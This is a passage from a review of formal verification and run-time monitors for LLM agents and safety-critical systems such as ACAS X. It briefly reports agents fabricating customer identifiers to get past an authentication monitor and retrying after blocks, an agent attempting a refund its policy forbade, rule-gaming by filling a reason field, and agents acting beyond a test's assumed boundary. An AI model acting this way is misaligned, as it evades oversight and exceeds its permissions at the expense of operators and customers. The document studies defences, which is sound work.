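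*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) takes this approach. According to Dantas and colleagues, it treats the language model as a source of arbitrary choices inside a finite-state machine and checks temporal-logic rules about the agent's memory, its tool calls, its use of add-on skills, and the points where a human must approve. Each group of rules has its own specification, so a developer can revise one group without rechecking the others. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Dantas and colleagues rate it as having a high risk of bias, so it is more useful as an example of the approach than as evidence of how well the approach works.

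There is some evidence that the connecting programs need checking. Dantas and colleagues describe another tool, AgentProof, which extracts a graph from a program and tests the graph against rules. Of 18 workflows, 27 per cent had structural defects and 55 per cent failed a rule about human approval. The tool took less than a second on graphs with up to 5,000 nodes.

A proof can also cover a particular language model if the task is small. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that queries the model for its action in each state the system can reach. These actions turn the task into a Markov chain, and a model checker calculates the probability of failure. The method works only if the model's choice depends solely on the current state. Querying the model takes most of the time and must be repeated whenever the prompt or the model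 version changes.

### Text and permitted calls

Because the proof leaves out the model, it doesn't cover the meaning of what the model writes. The booking agent could always follow the cancellation rule and still tell a customer that cancelling is free when it costs 200 dollars.

The same problem affects the text inside tool calls. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example plan that lets insured customers cancel if the stated reason is health or weather. Software can check that the reason field contains "weather", but not that there was a storm, so an agent that enters "weather" for every insured customer always passes.

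An agent can also do harm with calls that no rule forbids. An agent allowed to send email can send confidential data to the wrong person, and one allowed to edit a spreadsheet can fill it with false figures. The proof covers these outcomes only if the designer has marked them as failure states and given the program a way to detect them.

Checking facts against a trusted database helps with some of these cases. In one test by Kamath and colleagues, a simulated customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original payment method. The policy allowed refunds only to the original method or to an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its prompt but still tried to send the money to PayPal. Kamath and colleagues' rule blocks the refund by comparing the payment method in the tool call with the one in the order database.

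For gift cards, however, their formula checks only that the payment identifier contains the text "gift_card". The refund tool would have to check that the card exists and belongs to the customer. Kamath and colleagues call the formula a faithful translation of the policy, which shows how easy such a gap is to miss.

### Checking a call before it runs

*AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a small language for writing rules with three parts. The *trigger* is an event, such as a financial transaction. The *predicate* is a condition, such as the amount exceeding a threshold. The *enforcement* is what happens if the condition holds, such as asking the user to confirm. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by simulated household agents, and that each rule took milliseconds to evaluate.

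Many policies depend on the order of events or on stored data, and simple rules of this kind may not capture them. Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, expresses such policies in a language with terms such as "before", "after", "for all" and "exists". One rule requires the agent to look up the customer by email before it retrieves an order's details. The lookup must have succeeded, and the order must exist and belong to that customer.

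Agent-C checks these rules while the model is still writing the call:

1. It parses the unfinished text into a proposed tool call.
2. It fetches any stored data that the rules mention.
3. It translates the rules and the history of calls into a logical formula, and a solver determines whether the new call would break a rule.
4. If so, it goes back and generates a different continuation, with a penalty that discourages the same violation.
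5. It repeats this until the call complies or it reaches a retry limit.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C can go back to a single argument or function name. Commercial providers don't release the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C regenerates the whole call. Both versions prevent non-compliant calls from running.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. *Conformance* measures how well the agents followed the rules, and a task counts towards *utility* only if the agent completed it and obeyed the policy.

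| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

For open-weight models, average conformance was 38 per cent without protection, 82 per cent with AgentSpec and 100 per cent with Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues point out that AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to the data that tools read and change. But they developed Agent-C and ran this comparison themselves.

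### Predicting a violation

A monitor that waits until the last call before a violation is sometimes too late to prevent it. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and walking to the front door to collect a package are both allowed, but the robot has to turn back before the ten minutes are up.

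ProbGuard uses earlier runs to estimate the danger. A domain expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and ProbGuard counts how often one state follows another. In Wang and colleagues' example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to "stove on", so that transition gets a probability of about 0.17. These probabilities define a Markov chain, which, unlike a Markov decision process, has no choice of actions. ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability that the system will stay safe, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

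Suppose the robot is away from the kitchen and the stove is on. In the next step, it returns and finishes cooking with probability 0.6, stays away with probability 0.3, and breaks the rule with probability 0.1. The probability $x$ of staying safe then satisfies

$$x = 0.6 + 0.3\,x$$

which gives $x \approx 0.86$. A monitor with a threshold of 0.9 intervenes immediately, while one with a threshold of 0.8 does not.

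ProbGuard calculates this risk on the assumption that the agent will carry on as it did in the recorded runs. The failure probabilities behind a probabilistic shield, which TempestPy calculates, are instead the risk if the agent acts as safely as possible from now on. Once developers change the agent, the recorded runs no longer support ProbGuard's estimate. The estimate also depends on the choice of facts. If none of them records elapsed time, the chain gives the same 0.86 after one minute away as after nine.

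In tests with simulated household agents, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent when it responded to danger by prompting the agent again. The agents completed 80 per cent as many tasks as they did without the monitor. A stricter version that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent, but the agents completed even fewer tasks. In simulated driving, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance, at a threshold that raised no false alarms.

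Wang and colleagues also show how much data is needed to bound the error in the learned chain. The bound limits prediction error but doesn't guarantee that an intervention will succeed. *AgentGuard* (2025) describes a related monitor that keeps updating its model while the agent works. The monitor can therefore follow changes in behaviour, but its estimates for new behaviour are initially based on little data.

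### Verifying a plan before the first call

He and colleagues' system, Soteria, adds a step before the agent acts. A language model first writes a plan as a flowchart of tool calls and conditions, and a verifier checks every path through it. For a request to cancel reservation RES123, the model might propose this plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked.
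3. Cancel if the answer is 24 or less, and otherwise refuse.

The plan looks sensible and respects the airline's 24-hour limit. But the airline also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. With $c$ for a call that cancels a reservation and $c'$ for a call that checks its flown status, the rule is

$$\forall c\; \exists c' :\quad c' \prec c \;\land\; \mathit{id}(c') = \mathit{id}(c) \;\land\; \mathit{unflown}(c')$$

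Here $\prec$ means "happens before", and $\mathit{unflown}(c')$ means that the check found no flown flights.

The verifier follows each path through the plan without calling any tools, using symbols in place of real results, and logs the calls the plan would make. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the log contains a cancel call but no flown-status check, so the formula is false whatever the tools return. Soteria rejects the plan and reports the failed rule to the language model, which can then insert the missing check after step 1. The new plan must also refuse the cancellation if the check finds a flown flight, because the formula requires a favourable result.

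This rule requires a favourable report, whereas the earlier version of "check before cancelling" accepted any report. However, the new rule sets no limit on the report's age. If the first flight departs while the customer is still deciding, the earlier result still satisfies the formula.

Soteria also verifies that each call meets its tool's input requirements and that the plan cannot get stuck. It does the proofs with Dafny, the verifier that Amster and colleagues also used. The plan may not contain loops. To keep plans short, the language model can call standard procedures, such as a refund, as single steps that Soteria has already verified. With these procedures, 65 of 68 plans passed within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

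#### While the agent acts

The agent that carries out the plan is also a language model and may depart from the plan. A monitor therefore checks every tool call against the rules and the history. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and the remaining steps of the plan.

The agent may take other steps as long as they break no rule. For example, if the customer also asks about reservation RES456, the monitor allows the agent to look it up because the lookup is harmless, even though the plan doesn't mention it. He and colleagues also offer a strict mode for high-stakes work, which would block this lookup because it permits only the calls that the plan allows next.

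Verifying the plan also covers duties that come after an action, such as a rule that the agent must read a file back after writing it. A monitor that examines only past calls can stop a write but cannot make the agent read the file later. Soteria verifies that every successful path through the plan includes the later step, and checks for unfinished duties before the task ends.

#### Results on 207 tasks

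He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long computer tasks such as managing files. They compared it with four alternatives: no protection, AgentSpec, a monitor based on contracts, and a second language model that judges each action. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule. Each cell gives the success rate of the best alternative, followed by Soteria's:

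| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% → 60% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% → 62% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% → 88% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points, according to He and colleagues. With Soteria, the agents broke no rules in any of the tasks. None of the alternatives exceeded 93 per cent conformance with any model on any benchmark.

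The 100 per cent score is less informative than the success rates. He and colleagues counted violations using the same formulas that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor must score 100 per cent. The score shows that the software works, but not that the formulas capture the written policies. He and colleagues wrote 98 formulas with the help of a language model, reviewed them by hand, and corrected some and added others while auditing the results.

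They also added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success, violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success, violations |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 44%, 13 | 32%, 27 |
| Verified plan | 46%, 10 | 32%, 24 |
| Verified plan with standard procedures | 50%, 12 | 38%, 22 |
| The same with a monitor | 60%, 0 | 62%, 0 |

Verification alone added one successful task out of 50 for GPT-5.4-mini and none for Gemini 3 Flash. The monitor made the largest difference for both models. He and colleagues attribute much of Soteria's success to the guidance a verified plan gives after a blocked call. This is plausible, but they didn't test their monitor without a plan, so the experiment cannot separate the plan's effect from the monitor's.

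With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria also raised the cost of an airline task from 32 cents to about 80, because it makes a new plan after each message from the customer. On Toolathlon, which needs only one plan per task, the cost fell from 97 cents to 43.

### Blocking an action does not finish the task

*The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports a much worse outcome for two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench. According to a summary by Dantas and colleagues, the study's monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked a call, the agents often invented a customer identifier to get past the authentication check. The monitor blocked many of these attempts too, and the agents kept trying.

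This result is compatible with Soteria's because blocking rates and success rates measure different things. A monitor can block every unsafe action of an agent that never finishes a task. In He and colleagues' data, for example, GPT-5.4-mini with AgentSpec broke no rules in 93 per cent of the 43 Toolathlon tasks but completed none without a violation. Without protection, it completed five tasks, only one of them without a violation.

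Blocking 94 per cent of attempts also gives weaker protection when the agent keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 6 per cent chance of getting through, an agent that makes ten attempts has a 46 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

An agent's options after a blocked call also matter. Soteria gives the agent a list of remaining steps, and Agent-C makes the model generate a compliant call, which may be the authentication step it had skipped. The model's strength probably matters too, since Soteria's largest gain, on the retail tasks, came with Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of its four models. He and colleagues tested neither of the models from *The Verifier Tax*, so it is unclear how much a verified plan would have helped those models.

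Dantas and colleagues suggest another reason for the repeated failures, and note that no study has tested it. Models may have seen few blocked calls in training, so they may make more mistakes after a call is blocked. Each mistake leads to another unfamiliar situation. The total number of mistakes over $T$ steps can then grow in proportion to $T^2$ instead of $T$, according to a known result about imitation learning.

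The under 5 per cent figure doesn't by itself measure how much blocking hurts performance, since small models fail many of these tasks anyway. In Kamath and colleagues' retail tests, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B completed only 26 per cent of tasks in compliance with the policy when it had no protection, compared with 53 per cent with Agent-C.

Even with a plan, blocking can reduce how much work an agent completes. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2 per cent of the Toolathlon tasks without protection, counting those completed with violations, and 18.6 per cent under Soteria. Whether that is a loss depends on how harmful the violations were, since failing to read a file back is less serious than paying a refund to a thief.

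For the invented identifiers, Dantas and colleagues propose a more specific remedy, a monitor that compares every identifier with a trusted list. Of the seven systems they examined for this problem, only Agent-C addresses it, and only in part.

### Several agents at once

The guarantees for AgentSpec, Agent-C and Soteria each cover the calls of one agent, and they don't automatically extend to a team of agents. Suppose refunds totaling more than 500 dollars on an order need a manager's approval. If two agents each refund 300 dollars on the same order, monitors that each track only one agent's calls will approve both refunds, even though the 600-dollar total needs a manager's approval.

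A single monitor for all the agents, like the central shields for multi-agent learning, would catch this. It would have to process the calls one at a time, or both refunds could pass the check before either appeared in the log. Separate monitors would need contracts, such as a limit of 250 dollars for each agent.

#### Shared data

Even when each agent follows its own rules, the agents can interfere with one another through shared data. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes a team of agents that books trips. The flight agent reads that the trip begins on 14 June and spends several seconds writing a booking request. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The flight agent then books a flight for 14 June.

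Databases have similar problems, and Khan adapts the standard solutions. Language models make the problems harder because they can take seconds or minutes between reading data and acting on it, and nobody can take back an email after an agent has sent it. Khan defines five levels of protection. Level 0 allows all of the problems below, and each later level prevents one more:

| Level | Problem it adds protection against | How far Khan tested it |
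|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent acts on data that changed while it was generating its response | Running systems with live models |
| 2 | An agent acts on work that another agent later withdraws | Live, with no failures in 120 sessions in which a supervisor withdrew its plan |
| 3 | Tools take effect in the wrong order | Verified code under artificial schedules |
| 4 | An agent plans to use a tool that is no longer available | Verified code under artificial schedules |

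One way to reach level 1 is to lock data while an agent is working with it. Locking multiplied token use by at most 1.6 to 2.3, depending on the model. Another way is to let agents work without locks and reject a result if the data it was based on have changed. This used about 8 per cent more tokens on one workload. A faster variant skips the check for some operations, but 3 per cent of sessions on one workload then ended with an undetected error.

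Without protection, agents acted on outdated data in 1, 35 and 100 per cent of sessions on three workloads. These figures don't measure how common the problem is in practice, because Khan designed the workloads to produce the two extremes. But the underlying type of error does occur in real software, and Khan reproduced a case in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which one update silently overwrote another.

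Khan's proofs cover the network, but only the timing of reads, writes and tool calls. The two agents in the refund example could work with current data and still break the approval rule. The proofs also assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input, which some production systems enforce by recording outputs and replaying them. If this assumption fails, Khan's detectors are no longer guaranteed to find every problem.

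#### Messages between agents

Two standards cover much of the communication in these networks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic, connects an agent to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from Google, lets agents find one another and delegate tasks. Both define how to deliver a message but don't ensure that its content is true or that its sender is acting sensibly.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, built a filter that checks each message against the rules of a negotiation before delivering it. They tested it in 30 trials per condition with each of two models. Every negotiation with a structured protocol ended in agreement, compared with about 97 per cent of free conversations with one model and 93 per cent with the other, a difference of only one or two trials. The filter also made outcomes less variable.

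Their auction experiment shows the limits of such rules more clearly. In this type of auction, each bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. One model bid this amount in every trial and the other in only 3.3 per cent, although its bids were close. All of these bids can follow the protocol, since a filter without access to a bidder's valuation cannot distinguish an honest bid from a dishonest one. The experiments measure how often agents behave well but prove nothing about how a network behaves.

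### How the cost of verification grows

When the programs around several agents run together, their joint states multiply, as they did for the ten cars, even before the verifier considers shared data. Dantas and colleagues compare how different checks scale:

| Check | Cost | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each action with a rule at run time | constant per action | one agent |
| Verify a temporal rule for one agent's program | proportional to the number of states, exponential in the length of the rule | plans of 5 to 30 actions |
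| Verify the joint program of several agents | PSPACE-complete in the size of the separate programs | none in the 38 studies of the review |
| Decide what a group of agents can force, if all see everything | polynomial in the size of the joint game, for the simpler of two standard logics | none |
| Decide the same if each agent sees only part of the system and remembers everything | undecidable | none |

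The first row shows why run-time monitors are popular, but AgentSpec doesn't test its monitor with several agents. Two studies in the review, AgentVerify and one of a planner for factory robots, verify systems with several parts. Both merge the parts into a single automaton, so they don't address how agents interact when they run independently.

Dantas and colleagues consider the last row the realistic case, because language-model agents don't see one another's reasoning. The undecidability in that row affects questions about what agents with partial views *could* achieve if they chose their strategies well. To verify safety, a designer can still check whether a fixed set of programs keeps a rule whatever the language models do, by treating each language model as a nondeterministic choice and searching for a path to failure. With finitely many states, this question is always decidable, but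 answering it may take far too long. The search may also find a failure that is possible only because the formal model allows calls that no real agent would make.

### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 and graded the evidence for nine main claims, using a scale from medicine. A claim starts at "High" and drops a level for each type of weakness, such as a narrow set of tasks or a single supporting study. Seven of the nine ended at "Very Low", which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These seven include the claim that enforcement achieves 100 per cent conformance in closed domains, ProbGuard's warning times, and the low success rates in *The Verifier Tax*.

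The other two claims were rated "Moderate". The first is that none of 16 agents scored above 60 per cent on a safety benchmark with 2,000 test cases. The second is that language models write well-formed temporal-logic formulas more than 90 per cent of the time, though these formulas may not express what the user intended.

The grades may even be too high. Medical reviewers start observational studies at "Low", and Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that this stricter rule would lower their ratings. One person selected the studies, and a later check by three of the authors found 11 eligible papers that the review had missed, ten of them available before the original search. The 38 studies don't include Soteria, so the grades don't reflect its results.

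A low grade applies to a measured effect, not to a proof. If every call passes through a correct monitor, the monitor will enforce its formulas on any benchmark, and this guarantee doesn't need replication. More studies are needed to measure how much useful work agents can still do under a monitor and how often the formulas miss something important.

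## Judging a claimed guarantee

Developers say "guaranteed safe" about anything from a proof that covers every behaviour of a model to a perfect score on a benchmark. Somebody who has to decide whether to trust such a system, for example a regulator or a customer, can ask five questions in this order:

1. *What exactly does the proof cover?* The developer should be able to name the model, the assumptions and the failure states. If one of these is missing, there is no guarantee to assess yet.
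2. *Who checked the specification?* It should be somebody other than its author, and they should have confirmed that it rejects examples of bad behaviour.
3. *Is the proof exact, is it probabilistic, or did the developer only run tests?* An exact proof covers every run of the model. A probabilistic one needs a risk limit, a period and usually a confidence level. A test covers the runs that took place.
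4. *Does the running code match the verified model?* The usual places for a mismatch are timing, rounding and interfaces.
5. *What happens when an assumption fails?* Something has to detect the failure, and the system needs a planned response.

The order matters because a bad answer to one question can make the later ones pointless. For example, if the specification is wrong, showing that the code matches the model doesn't help.

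### From the model to the code

The car's control envelope shows how timing can break a guarantee. With a decision every 0.5 seconds, a car at 2 metres per second may accelerate if it is at least 4.25 metres from the wall. If the car accelerates from exactly that distance and a busy computer delays the next decision to 0.8 seconds, the car covers 1.92 metres and reaches 2.8 metres per second before it can brake. It then needs another 3.92 metres to stop, so it hits the wall even though the program evaluated the proven condition correctly.

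Interfaces can fail in simpler ways. If the sensor reports feet and the program expects metres, a car 3 metres from the wall appears to be almost 10 metres away.

Proofs about motion use real numbers, but computers store approximations, so a rounding error near the edge of the safe region can make an unsafe distance look safe. *Interval arithmetic* prevents this by storing a lower and an upper bound for each number. The program can then compare the smallest possible distance with the largest possible stopping distance.

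*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) closes much of this gap by generating the controller's program from the verified model, with proofs that connect the two. The team tried the result on ordinary robot hardware. A second prover, Isabelle/HOL, handles the interval arithmetic, according to the project's web page, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*. The team also built a verified checker for the proofs that KeYmaera X produces, which makes a bug in that prover less likely to go unnoticed. The main remaining question is whether the physical world behaves like the model, and monitors check this while the robot runs.

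### "Zero violations in 10,000 runs"

Suppose a company claims that its delivery robot is safe because it had zero violations in 10,000 runs. This claim contains no proof. At best it is statistical evidence, and we can calculate how strong it is. If each run independently has a probability $p$ of a violation, the probability of 10,000 clean runs is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability drops to 5 per cent:

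$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003$$

The 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean runs. After 10,000 clean test runs, a fleet that makes 10,000 runs a day could still have about three violations a day. Bounding the rate at one in a million would take about three million clean runs, and no number of runs brings the bound down to zero.

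Even the figure of 0.0003 depends on conditions that the company's claim leaves out:

- *The runs must be independent.* If the company repeated 100 scenarios 100 times each and the repeats were nearly identical, it has evidence from about 100 runs. The bound is then about 3 per cent.
- *The runs must be representative.* If 1 per cent of real trips are on ice and none of the tests were, the results are compatible with a violation on every icy trip.
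- *The company must not have picked the result.* A robot with a violation rate of 0.0003 has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the company tested 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passed is 64 per cent.
- *The test must detect violations.* If the robot's own monitor does the counting, any violation that the monitor misses is also missing from the score.

If the model includes ice, a proof covers icy trips however rare they are, but tests can reveal effects nobody thought to model. An assessor should therefore want both proofs and tests, and should not accept many of one in place of the other.

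### ACAS X

Large passenger aircraft carry a system called TCAS that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration led the development of a successor, ACAS X. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) examined the new system with its developers while it was still being built.

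ACAS X gives only vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It is meant to prevent a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The system looks up its advice in a huge table of scores, which the designers computed from a Markov decision process that weighs the risk of a near collision against the disturbance to the pilot. The table is designed to keep the average risk low, so nothing in its construction guarantees safety in any particular state.

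#### Deriving safe advice

Jeannin and colleagues checked the table indirectly. They first worked out, without using it, when each piece of advice is safe.

Take the advice to climb at a speed of at least $v_{lo}$. The aircraft has vertical speed $v$, and the pilot responds immediately with an acceleration of at least $a$. All heights and vertical speeds are relative to the other aircraft, the *intruder*. If $v$ is below $v_{lo}$, the lowest path that an obedient pilot can fly is

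$$h_n(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \dfrac{a}{2}t^2 & \text{until the aircraft reaches } v_{lo} \\[2ex] v_{lo}\,t - \dfrac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

Let the intruder start at horizontal distance $r$ and relative height $h$, and let the aircraft approach each other head-on at speed $r_v$. The advice is safe if, at every moment, the intruder is either far enough away horizontally or far enough below this path:

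$$\forall t \ge 0:\quad |r - r_v t| > 500 \;\;\text{ or }\;\; h < h_n(t) - 100$$

A pilot who climbs faster than the minimum only increases the separation, so checking the lowest path is enough. Jeannin and colleagues proved in KeYmaera that no near collision can occur if every piece of advice meets this condition. They also derived a formula without "at every moment" and proved it equivalent to the first. With the second formula, checking a table entry is simple arithmetic.

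The proof assumes that the system knows the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft, that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn. Versions with a delay also assume that the pilot responds within a set time.

#### Comparing it with the table

The table gives scores at a grid of points, each of which combines distances, speeds, directions and the previous advice. Jeannin and colleagues checked the advice at almost all of them:

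| | Pilot responds after 3 seconds | Pilot responds immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Points checked | 648,591,384,375 | 648,591,384,375 |
| The table's advice passes, or no advice does | 633,430,949,641 (97.7%) | 632,951,653,646 (97.6%) |
| The table's advice fails, but other advice passes | 15,160,434,734 (2.3%) | 15,639,730,729 (2.4%) |

The 97.7 per cent includes points where no advice passes, for example because the aircraft are already too close to avoid each other, so less than 97.7 per cent of the table is proved safe. The 2.3 per cent is not a collision rate, because the grid includes many situations that hardly ever occur in flight and its points are packed more closely where the danger is greater. The condition is also stricter than necessary, so advice that fails it may still work.

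Some of the disagreements were real problems. In one, the intruder is 4,000 feet away horizontally and 1,200 feet higher, and the horizontal gap closes at 180 feet per second. The pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and the intruder is descending at the same rate. If both continue, the pilot passes about 1,000 feet above the intruder 22 seconds later. But the table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot follows it and levels off, the two aircraft are within 67 feet of each other vertically when they meet. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the designers started to improve them.

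In many other cases, ACAS X would have corrected its advice a few seconds later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore includes a more lenient comparison, which accepts advice as *safeable* if some later advice can still guarantee separation. Testing 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration took about eight days on ten computers with 48 cores each.

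The number of disagreements fell from about 15 billion to between 31.6 million and 898.7 million, depending on the combination, or at most 0.14 per cent of the grid. At another 11 to 14 billion points, no advice passed even the lenient test. The remaining disagreements deserve more attention than the original billions, because later advice may not be able to repair them. In one example, both aircraft are descending and the intruder is 300 feet higher. The table's advice is to keep descending, but even the steepest descent that ACAS X can request would not get the aircraft out of the intruder's way in time, whereas a climb would.

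All these checks cover only the grid points. Between grid points, ACAS X interpolates the scores, so advice that is not the best at any corner of a grid cell can become the best inside the cell. The checks also leave out the adjustments ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground or when the other aircraft has the same system. The 2016 paper calls the comparison a thorough test, not a verification. So there is an exact proof about the safe regions and an almost exhaustive test of the table's grid, but no proof that ACAS X as a whole is safe.

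Simulation measures how often things go wrong in ordinary traffic. Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, simulated 500,000 encounters typical of US airspace with a slightly later version of ACAS X. The probability of a near collision was 0.000169 per encounter with ACAS X and 0.000278 with TCAS. At the lower rate, about 18 per cent of batches of 10,000 encounters would contain no near collision, and such a batch would have given the designers no information about the faulty timing estimates.

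Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) later relaxed the assumption about the intruder. In *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, they treat the encounter as a two-player game, so the intruder may change course.

### Checking the model while the system runs

A proof made before deployment can't establish that the model will match the real system on a particular day. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) addresses this by turning a verified model into monitors that check whether the model allows the system to get from one measurement to the next. It derives the condition they check from the model by proof, so the engineer doesn't have to guess which deviations matter.

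Suppose the model of the car states that braking reduces its speed by at least 1 metre per second every second. While the car is braking, the monitor then checks that

$$v_{\text{new}} \;\le\; v_{\text{old}} - t$$

where $t$ is the time in seconds between the measurements. If the car was moving at 2 metres per second and still moves at 1.8 after half a second, the check fails, because the speed should be 1.5 or less. Perhaps the road is icy. The monitor doesn't need to know the reason to report that the proof no longer applies.

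Another kind of ModelPlex monitor checks the controller's decisions before they take effect, and a fallback controller can take over if a decision fails the check. An early presentation, *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2014), described the method as Simplex for hybrid system models. Jeannin and colleagues discussed adding such a check to ACAS X to compare the table's final advice with the safe regions and replace that advice if necessary. The alternatives were to penalise unsafe advice when computing the table or to add a penalty to the scores in flight. The ModelPlex version has the clearest guarantee, but it needs an extra component in the aircraft.

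These monitors depend on the sensors, so if a faulty speedometer reports what the model predicts, the check passes even though the car hits the wall.

#### States that the plan did not foresee

A reaction plan has a related problem, because it may contain no row for the state the system is in. Atkins and Durfee (1997), in *Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States*, written with Kang Shin, add tests for such states to CIRCA. They point out that a system with limited sensors and computing time doesn't notice the unexpected unless somebody has scheduled a test for it. Their planner creates tests for three kinds of state:

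- In a *dead-end* state, the system is safe, but the current plan cannot reach the goal.
- A *removed* state is one that the planner foresaw but left out as unlikely, because the executor did not have time for every reaction.
- An *imminent-failure* state is one that the plan should never reach and from which a known process leads directly to failure.

Testing for each state separately would take too long, so the planner uses a decision-tree algorithm to find a small set of facts that separates the unforeseen states from the planned ones. The executor runs this test along with its other test-action pairs. If the test detects an unforeseen state, the planner works out which states the system could reach during replanning and builds a new plan that covers all of them.

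Atkins and Durfee tried this on a simulated F-16 whose landing gear went up just after the start of the final approach:

| Runs | Tests for unforeseen states | Command to lower the gear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | not in the plan | both crashed |
| 2 | yes | none available | one crashed when it ran out of fuel, and one landed after the gear came down by itself |
| 3 | yes | available | all three circled, lowered the gear and landed |

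Seven staged runs demonstrate the mechanism, but they don't show how often it would save an aircraft. CIRCA also doesn't guarantee when the new plan will be ready. Atkins and Durfee assumed that the aircraft was high enough to stay in the air until the planner finished, and they call the timely reaction a coincidence. CIRCA can test only for facts that its model contains, so it can't test for ice on the wings if the model has no variable for it.

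### What can still be promised after a mismatch

When the monitor detects weak braking, the original guarantee is gone, but the engineer may be able to give a new one under a weaker assumption. In the example, the car lost only 0.2 metres per second in half a second, which is a deceleration of 0.4. Suppose the brakes keep working at least that well. What follows depends on how much room is left:

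| Distance when braking began | Distance left at the alarm | Distance needed to stop | What the new assumption guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 5.05 m | 4.05 m | the car stops before the wall |
| 3 m | 2.05 m | 4.05 m | the car hits the wall at no more than about 1.3 m/s |

Both starting positions are safe under the original proof, since a car with working brakes needs only 2 metres to stop, but in the second case the alarm comes too late to prevent a crash. For alarms to be useful, a designer therefore has to leave a margin beyond what the proof requires.

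Kouskoulas and colleagues build this kind of retreat into a safety controller for ACAS X. Like a Simplex fallback, the controller takes over only at the last safe moment. If no advice can guarantee the required 100 feet of vertical separation, it picks the advice with the largest guaranteed separation, even if that is only 60 feet.

They tested it on encounters chosen because ACAS X gives bad advice in them. As long as the simulated sensors behaved as assumed in the proof, the controller prevented every near collision. Then they added realistic sensor noise without configuring the controller to account for it. In one encounter, the true horizontal distance fell smoothly from 600 to 500 feet, while the estimates jumped between about 50 and 800 feet. With ACAS X alone, about 90 per cent of these encounters resulted in a near collision, and adding the safety controller cut this to about 45 per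 cent.

Halving the failures is useful, but it is a measured result, not a guarantee. The controller calculates its worst-case separation from the same noisy estimates, so a calculated minimum of 60 feet can also be wrong. After a mismatch, a proven guarantee applies only if the measured state is right and the system follows the model, or a weaker one, from then on.

Some mismatches leave no fallback because the assumption that fails is about the system's boundary. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing in July had acted beyond the boundary the test's designers had assumed.

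### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes basing guarantees for advanced AI systems on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For ACAS X, the equations of flight are the world model, and the limits of 500 and 100 feet are the specification. The proposal allows different levels of rigour in each part. For example, the verifier may bound the probability of a violation instead of proving that none can occur.

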